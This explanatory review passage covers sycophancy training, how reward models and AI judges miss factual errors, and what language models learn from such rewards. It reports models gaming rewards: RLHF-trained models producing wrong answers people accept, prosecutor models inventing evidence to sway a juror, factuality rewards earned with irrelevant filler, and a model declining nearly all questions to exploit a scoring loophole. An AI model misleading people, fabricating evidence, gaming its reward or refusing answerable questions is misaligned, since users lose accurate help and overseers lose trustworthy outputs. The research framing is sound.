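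Models can also respond to something that only looks like an argument. Some of the follow-up messages, for example, include the claim that an answer "follows from the key fact in the question" without naming the fact. Qwen2.5-7B gave in to these messages 72.1% of the time and to pushback with no rationale 38.1% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 89.7% and 84.7%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that detailed reasoning made models more likely to change their answers even when its conclusion was wrong.

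Ma and colleagues' notes are better evidence, because they contain relevant facts or a worked solution. But every note supports the correct answer, so a model that believed every note would get a perfect updating rate. Neither study tests whether a model can distinguish good evidence from bad. Both show that reducing sycophancy can make a model less responsive to information in general, which is harmful when the information is sound.

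### Training on both good and bad persuasion

If training only to resist makes a model stubborn, one remedy is to reward it for accepting good corrections too. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, created the training data from debates between two small models about trivia questions:

1. Each model answers the question independently.
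2. The models take turns to reply. At each turn, the researchers generate several alternative replies, some from a model told to be receptive and some from one told to resist, so that the debate branches like a tree.
3. Each reply earns a point if its answer is correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it.
4. Where two alternative replies give different answers, training favours the one with more points.

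Training therefore favors replies that keep a correct answer or accept a correction. The researchers used equal numbers of both kinds of example. They tested the trained models on debates in which half of the arguments would turn a correct answer into a wrong one and half would do the reverse. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Training | Correct when it should resist | Correct when it should accept | Overall |
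|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist left the model almost unable to accept corrections. It also didn't improve average resistance, partly because some of the trained versions refused to answer questions. Training the model both to resist and to accept improved both abilities. The 70B model also stopped changing its mind when a user asked "Are you sure?" Its accuracy after that question was 73.4%, compared with 40.1% without the training. Results for smaller models were less consistent. Mistral-7B's resistance rose from 25.3% to 53.0%, but its accuracy when it should accept a correction fell from 65.6% to 59.2%.

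These results look better than those of Ma and colleagues' joint training, which also used preference pairs of both kinds. One reason may be that Ma and colleagues' pairs were unbalanced. For Llama-3.1, 875 rewarded updating and only 336 rewarded resisting. The tests also differ, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues drew their training and test debates from the same source of trivia questions.

It is less clear that the balanced models learned to judge evidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 95.9% accuracy whether the trained Llama-3.1-8B would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. It switched when it gave the alternative a higher probability. This works well for trivia that a model partly remembers, but it would be less helpful when a reference note reports something new or surprising, because the model would then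 give the correct answer a low probability. The analysis didn't measure the quality of the arguments, so it can't show whether the arguments also affected the model's answers.

### Training for the same answer with and without a user's opinion

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore the user's opinion altogether. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both pair a plain question with a copy in which the user says they prefer a certain wrong answer. One version trains the model to give the copy the same response it gave the plain question. The other trains it to have similar internal activations over the text the two prompts share.

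Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training and about 80% after either version of consistency training. Its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions rose slightly, from 81.4% to 82.3% or 83.3%, depending on the version. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 86.0% to 89.2% or 86.7%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.1% or 87.8%. Both models thus kept their general knowledge fairly well. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much, but their sycophancy test included only wrong suggestions, so it didn't measure whether the models had also stopped using correct ones.

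Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether four kinds of consistency training made two small models ignore good hints as well as bad ones. They compared correct and incorrect hints on questions that the models got wrong without help. After training, both kinds of hint had lost about the same amount of influence. Two attempts to make the training depend on whether the hint was correct mostly weakened the training's effect.

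However, these results don't show that the models ignored good evidence. The hints were bare statements such as "I believe the answer is B", which Gupta and colleagues describe as offering no valid evidence. A model can tell a correct hint from an incorrect one only by using what it already knows. In the training data, the hint was correct on 239 of 1,213 questions, or about 20%. A random choice among four options would be right 25% of the time, so ignoring the hints was the best policy. A better test of whether models have stopped updating on good evidence would use reference notes like those Ma and colleagues provide.

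The training also did not always teach models to ignore unsupported opinions wherever they appeared in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues always placed the hint before the question during training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. Training with hints in several positions made one of the other methods work for hints at the end too, but the resulting models were no better at distinguishing correct hints from wrong ones.

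Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well to begin with, because its own answers are the training target. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods that reliably reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is scored) consistently increased sycophancy. The paper's tentative explanation is that agreeing with the user is already a coherent habit, so rewarding consistency strengthens it.

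Training can also reward correct answers instead of consistent ones. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that used reinforcement learning with hints that were correct half the time. The model earned a reward for the right answer whether or not it matched the hint, and the trained models still performed well when the hint was correct. This method requires questions with known answers, whereas consistency training can use any question the model already answers acceptably.

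## Do reward models and AI judges notice factual errors?

Reward models and AI judges detect many factual errors but also miss many, and they usually do much better when they can compare an answer with a reliable source. The errors they miss matter because developers use reward models to train other models and AI judges to compare finished ones.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A typical reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, each with a record of which answer somebody preferred. The model gives every answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability. For a request x and answers A and B:

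P(A preferred to B) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result.

The training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the formula gives the answer that won. If A won, the loss is 0.31. If B won, it is 1.31, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. Like the cross-entropy loss described earlier, this loss measures whether the prediction was right, but not which features of the answers led to that prediction.

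The record also doesn't include the reason an answer won. Suppose two answers are identical except for one false sentence, and only 20% of labellers notice it. Those who notice choose the accurate answer and the rest choose at random, so the accurate answer wins 60% of the time. This result fits a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Suppose also that confident wording beats hesitant wording 70% of the time when both answers are accurate, which fits a difference of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the two effects add, a confident answer with the false sentence scores 0.44 higher than a hesitant, accurate one, and the formula predicts that labellers will prefer it 61% of the time.

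In this example, the false sentence lowers the reward model's score, but only slightly, because the labellers rarely noticed the error.

The comparisons used to train a reward model affect how well it recognises accurate answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from five small language models, using two collections of comparisons, Tulu and Skywork. The versions trained on Tulu scored 8.5 to 12.9 percentage points higher on a test of factual accuracy, but 7.4 to 22.4 points lower on a test of whether answers kept to the question. Tulu contains more than three times as many comparisons as Skywork, but its size can't explain why the models trained on it did worse on the second test.

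The preferences in Tulu came from GPT-4o, not from people, so a reward model trained on them can miss the same errors that an AI judge misses.

### Choosing the accurate answer out of four

Malik and colleagues built their factuality test as follows:

1. They took requests that people had sent to chatbots and had nine language models answer them. Some answers were ordinary attempts, while others came from models instructed to include subtle factual errors.
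2. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate.
3. The researchers put one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each group. The researchers discarded the groups on which it disagreed with GPT-4o, about 30% of them.

This left 475 groups. In one, the request is to explain the differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One inaccurate answer mentions a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. Another gives each team at least four innings in a Test match, when the maximum is two.

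A reward model passes if it gives the accurate answer the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. LMUnit, an AI judge built on a 72-billion-parameter model, had the best result among the leading systems, at 87.2%. The best conventional reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward, reached 84.6%. General-purpose models acting as judges ranged from 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 82.7% for Claude Opus 4.

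All these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *RewardBench 2* covers 188 systems and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. That status applies to the benchmark's six parts together, not to the factuality part alone.

The test was hardest when all three inaccurate answers were ordinary attempts. Errors that a model makes on instruction are apparently easier to detect than its natural mistakes, possibly because planted errors can be odd, like the cricket bonus. A natural mistake is one that a language model treated as plausible, and a reward model built from a similar language model may do the same. The final test includes slightly more planted errors than natural ones, so its scores probably overstate how well reward models detect the mistakes that occur in practice.

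The labels have a similar weakness. They come from two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and although the researchers spot-checked them, an error that both models missed would count as accurate. The researchers discarded cases where the models disagreed, which made the remaining labels more reliable but may also have removed the hardest cases. A score of 87.2% therefore measures agreement with the two models on cases where they agreed with each other.

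### One false statement in a long answer

The four answers in a RewardBench 2 group also differ in wording, length and detail, so a reward model can sometimes pick the right one without noticing the error. Huang and colleagues removed most of these differences in the insertion test mentioned earlier. They had a Gemini 2.5 model write answers to 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They made two copies of each answer, then inserted a false statement in one and a similar but true statement at the same place in the other. GPT-4o wrote the statements to fit the surrounding text. The reward model should prefer the copy with the true statement.

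The inserted true statement is a control. If only one copy had an insertion, a reward model might score that copy lower because the insertion interrupts the text.

The researchers made one insertion for every 1,000 tokens. The total of 7,200 pairs implies that each insertion had its own pair, so an 8,000-token answer appeared in eight pairs, each with the false statement in a different place. The eight lengths give 36 pairs per request, or 3,600 for the 100 requests. The other 3,600 pairs contained harmful statements instead of false ones.

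Only two models were tested, and they had different weaknesses. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally less accurate on longer ones. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. The other model, a Skywork reward model that outputs only a number, was much less affected by length and detected errors best near the end of an answer.

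Huang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model learned to focus on later text because the two texts in a training pair begin with the same request and differ only in the answer. This explains why the model might neglect the request, but not why it would neglect the first half of an answer, since the answers can differ from the first word.

The test is lenient in that any score difference in the right direction counts as a success, however small. The two copies differ only in the insertion. In practice, a reward model compares answers that differ in many ways, and the other differences can easily outweigh a slight penalty for a false statement.

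### Does the score depend on the question?

A reward model should also notice when a sound-looking answer doesn't fit the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics problems. Its reward models learned from solutions labelled correct or incorrect instead of from comparisons, and the score estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

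The researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They then repeated the selection with the question removed or swapped with one from another problem. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across four sets of problems.

| What the reward model saw | Stronger solver, N = 16 | Weaker solver, N = 8 |
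|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

With the stronger solver, removing the question reduced performance by only 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues also measured how much the reward models' scores changed. Removing the question changed them least, swapping it for another changed them more, and replacing its numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on simple word problems. The researchers conclude that reward models judge whether a text is consistent and don't really understand the problem.

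A simpler explanation is that the solution usually repeats the details that matter in the question. If the question asks what 12 pens cost at £3 each, the solution probably begins "12 pens at £3 each cost 12 × 3". A teacher could mark this without seeing the question, but would mark it wrong if shown a question about 20 pens. This explains why removing the question matters little and altering its numbers matters a lot, without assuming any lack of understanding.

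The results for the weaker solver also fit this explanation. A weak model is more likely to misread a question or leave out part of it, so its solutions should be harder to mark without the question. Removing the question eliminated 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained from selection, or 29%. For the stronger solver, the share was 19%, but it was based on a gain of only 2.1 points and was unstable. With four solutions instead of 16, it rose to half. The stronger solver's loss of 0.4 points therefore looks small partly because selection added so little.

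The results also don't show that these reward models were excessively invariant to the question. Removing a question isn't a decisive change if the solution still reveals what it was. Changing the numbers is decisive because it makes a correct solution wrong, and the scores did change. The researchers measured only the size of these score changes, not their direction, so some scores may have risen when they should have fallen. A more direct test would use solutions that correctly solve a misread problem without restating it.

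The conclusion is more useful as a warning about factual errors than about arithmetic ones. A reward model can catch an arithmetic slip by comparing one line of a solution with the next, but it can't catch a wrong date this way if the rest of the answer is consistent with that date.

### What AI judges missed in 2024

AI judges are popular partly because they often agree with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often had moderate to strong agreement with experts, though this varied widely between tasks. But a judge can agree with experts on most answers and still miss every serious error. If 5% of answers contain a serious error, a judge that approves every answer agrees 95% of the time with an expert who rejects only those answers.

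An early study, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), therefore tested judges on errors that its researchers had introduced. They started with 500 requests and GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them. They had the same model alter the answers, and graduate students checked the results. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contained one of 22 kinds of flaws, including factual errors, calculation mistakes and ignored instructions. The other 516 had changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as paraphrases.

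On average, the judges missed over half of the damaged answers. When a judge scored one answer at a time, a miss meant it didn't lower the score. The table shows the misses for GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge at noticing damage, on the 483 answers with factual damage.

| Change to the answer | Missed when giving only a score | Missed when also explaining the score |
|---|---|---|
| A similar but false fact, such as "magnetism" for "electricity" | 56% | 51% |
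| A wrong name, such as "London" for "Poland" | 67% | 51% |
| An added false fact | 65% | 56% |
| A wrong number, such as 1887 for 1987 | 70% | 59% |
| The opposite of a fact | 57% | 46% |
| An essential fact removed | 94% | 64% |
| All six | 67% | 54% |

The other three judges missed between 73% and 95% of the factual damage when they had to explain their scores.

With detailed scoring rules, GPT-4 Turbo missed more factual errors but seemed to distinguish them better from harmless edits. With the simpler prompt that asked for an explanation, it lowered its score for 46% of the factual errors and changed it for 29% of the harmless edits. With the detailed rules, the figures were 27% and 4%, so the gap grew from 17 percentage points to 23. Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simpler prompts were better at revealing subtle errors, but the results for harmless edits suggest otherwise.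 The comparison is rough, because the harmless edits were not limited to factual answers.

GPT-4 Turbo did far better when it also saw a reference answer. It gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual damage, but to only 63% of the harmless versions. The reference was also the original answer that the researchers had altered to make the damaged one, so the judge only had to find the difference between two nearly identical texts. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to just 1% of the answers with factual damage, but also to only 13% of the harmless versions, so its low rate was mostly due to harsh marking.

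These judges are now several generations old, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current models. The study's lasting contribution is its method of testing judges on both damaged and harmlessly changed versions of the same answers.

### Judges with and without the source

Newer judges still have trouble when they can't see the material an answer should be based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked how much it usually costs to add a second floor to a home. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

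The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 1,100 claims, each paired with a document. People had already labelled whether the document supported the claim. The researchers scored each judge by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims it flags and the share of supported claims it accepts. A judge that flags everything catches 100% of the unsupported claims but accepts 0% of the supported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

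The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Having the documents made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

Part of this result follows from what the judge is asked. To decide whether a document supports a claim without seeing the document, even a very capable judge has to rely on how plausible the claim sounds. The result doesn't necessarily extend to widely known facts, which a more capable judge may know without seeing a document. But many answers depend on a specific document, such as a contract, a patient's notes or a news article.

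Lacking a source doesn't always make a judge too lenient. The next table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained errors.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| A summary written by a person | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
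| The article and the person's summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article, the judge flagged nearly every sentence, so its verdict barely depended on whether the sentence was true. It would still have scored very well on a test that counted only missed errors. With the article, the judge rejected fewer correct sentences but didn't find more errors.

The choice of scoring method can have the same effect. In another experiment, a judge looked for errors in answers based on retrieved passages. When a small language model decided which of the judge's complaints matched which marked errors, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. When the researchers instead counted any complaint that quoted the faulty text, the figures were 95% without the source and 92% with it. Under this second method, a judge that quotes most of an answer can get credit for an error it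 didn't notice. The results for the 1,100 claims avoid this problem because the judge only had to accept or reject each claim.

The table also shows that a correct reference answer can make a judge less accurate. Kumar and colleagues point out that one good summary may include facts that another leaves out. A judge comparing the two may treat those facts as errors, and in this experiment it did so even with the article available. The reference answer helped on questions with a single correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. References succeeded in the 2024 study because it was a special case of this kind, in which the reference matched the answer almost word for word.

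### Not knowing, not checking and not penalising

A judge can fail to penalise a factual error for three reasons. It may not have learned the fact, it may not check the answer against what it has learned or been shown, or it may detect the error without lowering the score. The score is unchanged in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

The judge missed the error in the reply about the cost of a second floor because it didn't know the relevant facts. It flagged the error once it saw the passages containing the evidence. A false belief can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In an experiment on short answers to questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question made the judge think of its own answer and reject anything different. The wording of the two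 prompts also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

Many of GPT-4 Turbo's misses in 2024 are more likely to be due to a failure to check facts than a lack of knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo had written the original answers, so it was often judging a changed version of a fact it had stated correctly. However, a model that can produce a fact when writing may not always recall it when reading. GPT-4o had more trouble with errors in the middle of long answers than with the same kinds of error elsewhere, which also suggests a failure to check.

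A judge may not use the source it is given. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged summaries of long documents, seeing the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Its score was no better when the researchers selected evidence for it in advance (0.680 compared with 0.692), so trouble finding the relevant passage probably doesn't explain the small gain. In other tasks, finding the right passage can be enough. In the experiment with retrieved passages, the three sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the source and let the judge find 98% as many errors as the whole source did.

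To find errors that the judge detected but didn't penalise, Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo check whether the judge's explanations mentioned a mistake in the damaged answers whose scores hadn't fallen. Some did, so the judge had apparently detected the error but either failed to account for it in the score or treated it as too minor to matter. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly. The explanations didn't mention most of the missed errors either, which suggests one of the other two causes.

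The scoring scale can also keep a judge from penalizing an error. If a judge can give only 1, 2 or 3 points, one wrong date in a long, otherwise excellent answer may not seem to justify losing a point. When the researchers replaced this scale with one from 1 to 5, detection improved slightly.

Ties caused a larger problem in the main test of Long-form RewardBench, which covers the overall quality of long answers. GPT-4o identified the best answer 41.1% of the time when it scored each answer separately, and 60.9% of the time when it saw all the answers together and had to choose. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 40.8% to 73.6%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to judges giving several answers the same score, which the test counts as a failure.

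Asking a judge to choose between answers doesn't solve the problem for factual errors, however. When GPT-4 Turbo compared each original answer in the 2024 study with a version altered to be factually wrong, it failed to prefer the original in 42% to 63% of cases, depending on the prompt.

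## What does a model learn from a reward that cannot see an error?

If a reward gives the same scores to answers with and without a certain error, training a language model on that reward does not directly reduce the error. The error may persist, or it may become more or less common because of other features of the answers that contain it.

### How a reward changes the frequency of an error

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a request, a reward scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The measure from Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues mentioned at the start is called reward error sensitivity. For a reward R and an error e:

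sensitivity(R, e) = | average reward with e − average reward without e |

A simple case shows why this difference matters. Suppose each answer's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Let p be the share of answers that contain the error, m₁ their average reward, and m₀ the average reward of the rest.

- The overall average reward is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀.
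- Answers with the error exceed this average by (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).
- Their share therefore changes at the rate p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

If 20% of answers contain the error and their average reward is 0.1 lower than that of the other answers, the rate is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.016. If the averages are equal, the rate is zero. If answers with the error score 0.1 higher, the rate is +0.016 and the error spreads. The sensitivity is 0.1 in the first and last cases because it leaves out the sign of the difference, so a high sensitivity is useful only if answers with the error get a lower reward.

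Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues prove a related theorem for policy-gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning methods for language models. These methods subtract a baseline from each reward and use the difference, called the advantage, to adjust the model. If the sensitivity is zero and the baseline equals the average reward, answers with and without the error both have an average advantage of zero. They conclude that the expected update does not systematically raise or lower the probability of the error.

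The theorem concerns averages, and an error can become more common even when the averages start out equal. Suppose 20% of answers contain an error and half of those are confidently worded. The confident ones score 1, the hesitant ones score 0, and every answer without the error scores 0.5. Answers with and without the error both average 0.5, so the sensitivity is zero. After one step of the simple rule above, the confident answers with the error grow from 10% to 15% of the total, and the hesitant ones shrink from 10% to 5%. Answers with the error now average 0.75, so further training makes the error more common.

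The paper acknowledges that correlated features can change the error rate in this way. Its prediction that errors decline in proportion to the sensitivity applies only to errors independent of everything else the reward responds to.

### A simulation with invisible errors

The researchers checked their prediction in a simulation of training on database queries. The simulated model is just two adjustable probabilities, one of filtering the data wrongly, which starts at 0.30, and one of joining tables wrongly, which starts at 0.20. It doesn't write any queries. The reward checks only a query's result, which filtering errors change 90% of the time. When joining errors never changed the result, their rate was still 0.20 after 2,000 training steps, while the rate of filtering errors fell to 0.004.

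When 30% of joining errors changed the result, the rate of joining errors fell to 0.054 after 500 steps. With a separate check for each kind of error, it fell to 0.021. It still fell to 0.033 when the checks missed 10% of errors and wrongly flagged 20% of queries without the error.

The researchers didn't train a language model. They also made the two kinds of error independent, so the simulation can't show what happens when an invisible error tends to accompany something that raises the reward.

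The paper estimates that, for real queries, checks using only the database take about 30 milliseconds per query and detect 45% to 60% of errors in meaning. Over 400,000 scored queries, these checks would increase scoring time from 5.5 hours to 8.9. Adding checks by a language model would raise the detection rate to between 65% and 89% but increase scoring time to 64 hours. Some of the checks also flag more correct queries than incorrect ones. The paper therefore recommends reserving at least half of the total reward for a correct result, so that false alarms can never make a correct query score lower than an incorrect one.

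### Did human feedback teach models to mislead?

An early experiment with real language models suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows, in percentage points, how their judgements changed after the models' training.

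| Task and reward | Outputs that people approved | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | +23.5 |
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 | +24.1 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | +18.3 |

The outputs hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. The programming reward was designed to miss many errors. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, but the reward gave full marks to any program that passed the two simplest. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and partly wrong, but that passed the tests people tried.

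Later work has considerably weakened the results for stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore score how convincing an argument sounded but had little basis for judging whether it was right. The model in training received only the opening of each story, which GPT-4o judged too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions.

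Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason in writing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. With the newer model but without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story.

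They repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human study. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text either. The original study is therefore better evidence of what a model learns from a reward that can barely detect errors than of what it usually learns from human feedback, since developers can often give a reward model the relevant text.

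### When the reward favours the error

In a more recent experiment, Wei, Desai and colleagues (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, 2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model. Its reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction. When the juror started at 10%, the average number of invented claims per case rose from about one to more than six in 100 training steps.

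Before training, arguments with invented or distorted evidence were already among those most strongly associated with a convinced juror, even after the researchers adjusted for the case and the prompt. In the simple equation above, m₁ − m₀ was therefore probably positive, so training would make the error more common. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with success, so the reward didn't require the models to invent evidence, but it did nothing to discourage them.

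The model that played the juror also counted the invented claims afterwards. It could recognise many of them when asked to look for them, but the reward didn't depend on that count.

### True claims about the wrong subject

A reward designed to improve accuracy can also miss errors. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares five published methods for making answers more factual, all applied to the same 8-billion-parameter model. On a common set of tests, none was substantially better than the original model.

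One method, FactGRPO, divides an answer into T claims and counts the S claims that a web search supports. It then computes

reward = S / (1 + T) + bonus

where the bonus is 0.1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

One request was for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The trained model replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The researchers call such true but irrelevant claims "filler". The answer scored 0.93 for factuality, the score for 13 supported claims out of 13. If the model had stopped after saying it had no information, it would probably have made no checkable claims and scored 0. A biography with ten relevant claims, half of them supported, would score 5/11, or 0.45, plus at most 0.1 for the bonus.

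The formula clearly rewards filler, but the study doesn't show that training on it produced more filler. Filler appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers, which ranged up to 46%. Amatya and colleagues also ran only about a tenth of the published training, and the average reward barely rose. Even these percentages may be too high. Two of the researchers checked a sample of claims, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels.

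KnowRL, another of the five methods, has a different loophole. Its reward includes 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below two thirds. In the researchers' first four runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of questions. With the published settings and a preparatory stage of training, it almost never declined, so a model doesn't always learn to exploit the loophole.

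The version that KnowRL's developers released declined 93% of 500 short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### Mistakes in a reward that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of reward error that make little difference to training. A wrong score hardly matters if the model almost never gives that answer, because an answer's effect on training depends on its probability. A wrong score below the model's average reward is also usually harmless, because training won't favour that answer. The exception is when the answer was actually the best one.

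Other mistakes can even help. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The model gives them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79, so its average reward is −0.62. In the simplest version of the paper's theory, an answer's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its reward above the average:

- Best answer: 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016
- Mediocre answer: 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284

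The logit of the mediocre answer rises more than 17 times as fast. The model soon gives that answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the best answer is too rare to gain much. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the model moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

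This result offers little reassurance about factual errors that the reward misses. The mistake that helps is scoring a flawed answer too low, but a reward that misses an error scores the answer too high. That is harmless mainly when the error is rare or when answers containing it still score below average. The proof also covers only a simplified model that responds to a single request.

In a more realistic test, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the standard of quality. They measured each reward model's accuracy in two ways: the usual way, and one that discounts mistakes likely to be harmless. The new measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A reward model's accuracy is therefore a weak guide to how well a language model trained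 on it will turn out.

The theory also gives a reason to be cautious about adding separate checks to a reward, because they give partial credit to flawed answers. The researchers trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could leave the model following only the easy one, whereas rewarding it only when it followed both let it learn both. In some other cases, partial credit worked better.

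### Penalising the error or creating it on purpose

The most direct fix is to penalise the error, though a penalty only works on errors that the checker detects. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining penalties for dishonest strategies with guidance on acceptable ones and a few honest examples. Training the prosecutors to recognise invented evidence didn't reliably make them more honest on its own. A model that can recognise a false claim can still make it if the reward favours doing so.

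Developers can also retrain the reward model. In the earlier example of learning from comparisons, the accurate answer won only 60% of the time because most labellers missed the false sentence. If developers create the error themselves, they can label every pair correctly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to produce pairs of answers that differ mainly in one attribute that should affect the score.

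Such an edit may also change something irrelevant, and the reward model could learn to rely on that instead. The method therefore adds pairs labelled as ties. Some of these pairs combine two answers to one question with an unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so the reward model should not score one higher for having bullet points.

This approach teaches a reward model only about the kinds of error that developers think to create. Deliberate errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones, as the factuality test in RewardBench 2 suggests.

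### Checking claims against sources

A reward model that compares answers with a source can catch claims the source doesn't support, but it may accept a wrong answer that the source seems to support. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the novel *1984* was written. A document says that the novel was published in 1949, and an answer says that it was written that year. The answer appears to match the document, but the paper gives 1948 as the year of writing.

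Their reward model first judges whether the documents support a sentence, then reasons about whether the sentence is correct. The researchers tested it on answers to search queries and measured how well it found incorrect sentences by the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. The new model scored 0.34, compared with 0.26 for a reward model trained only on scores for whole answers and 0.32 for one trained on labels for each sentence. Further reinforcement learning raised its score to 0.345, which is still modest. If the two shares were equal at that score, the model would miss about two thirds of the errors, and about two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

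About 87% of the sentences in the extra training were correct, so a reward model could earn a high reward by rarely flagging anything. Reinforcement learning helped the model detect wrong sentences better only after the researchers added a reward for catching errors and a penalty for missing them.

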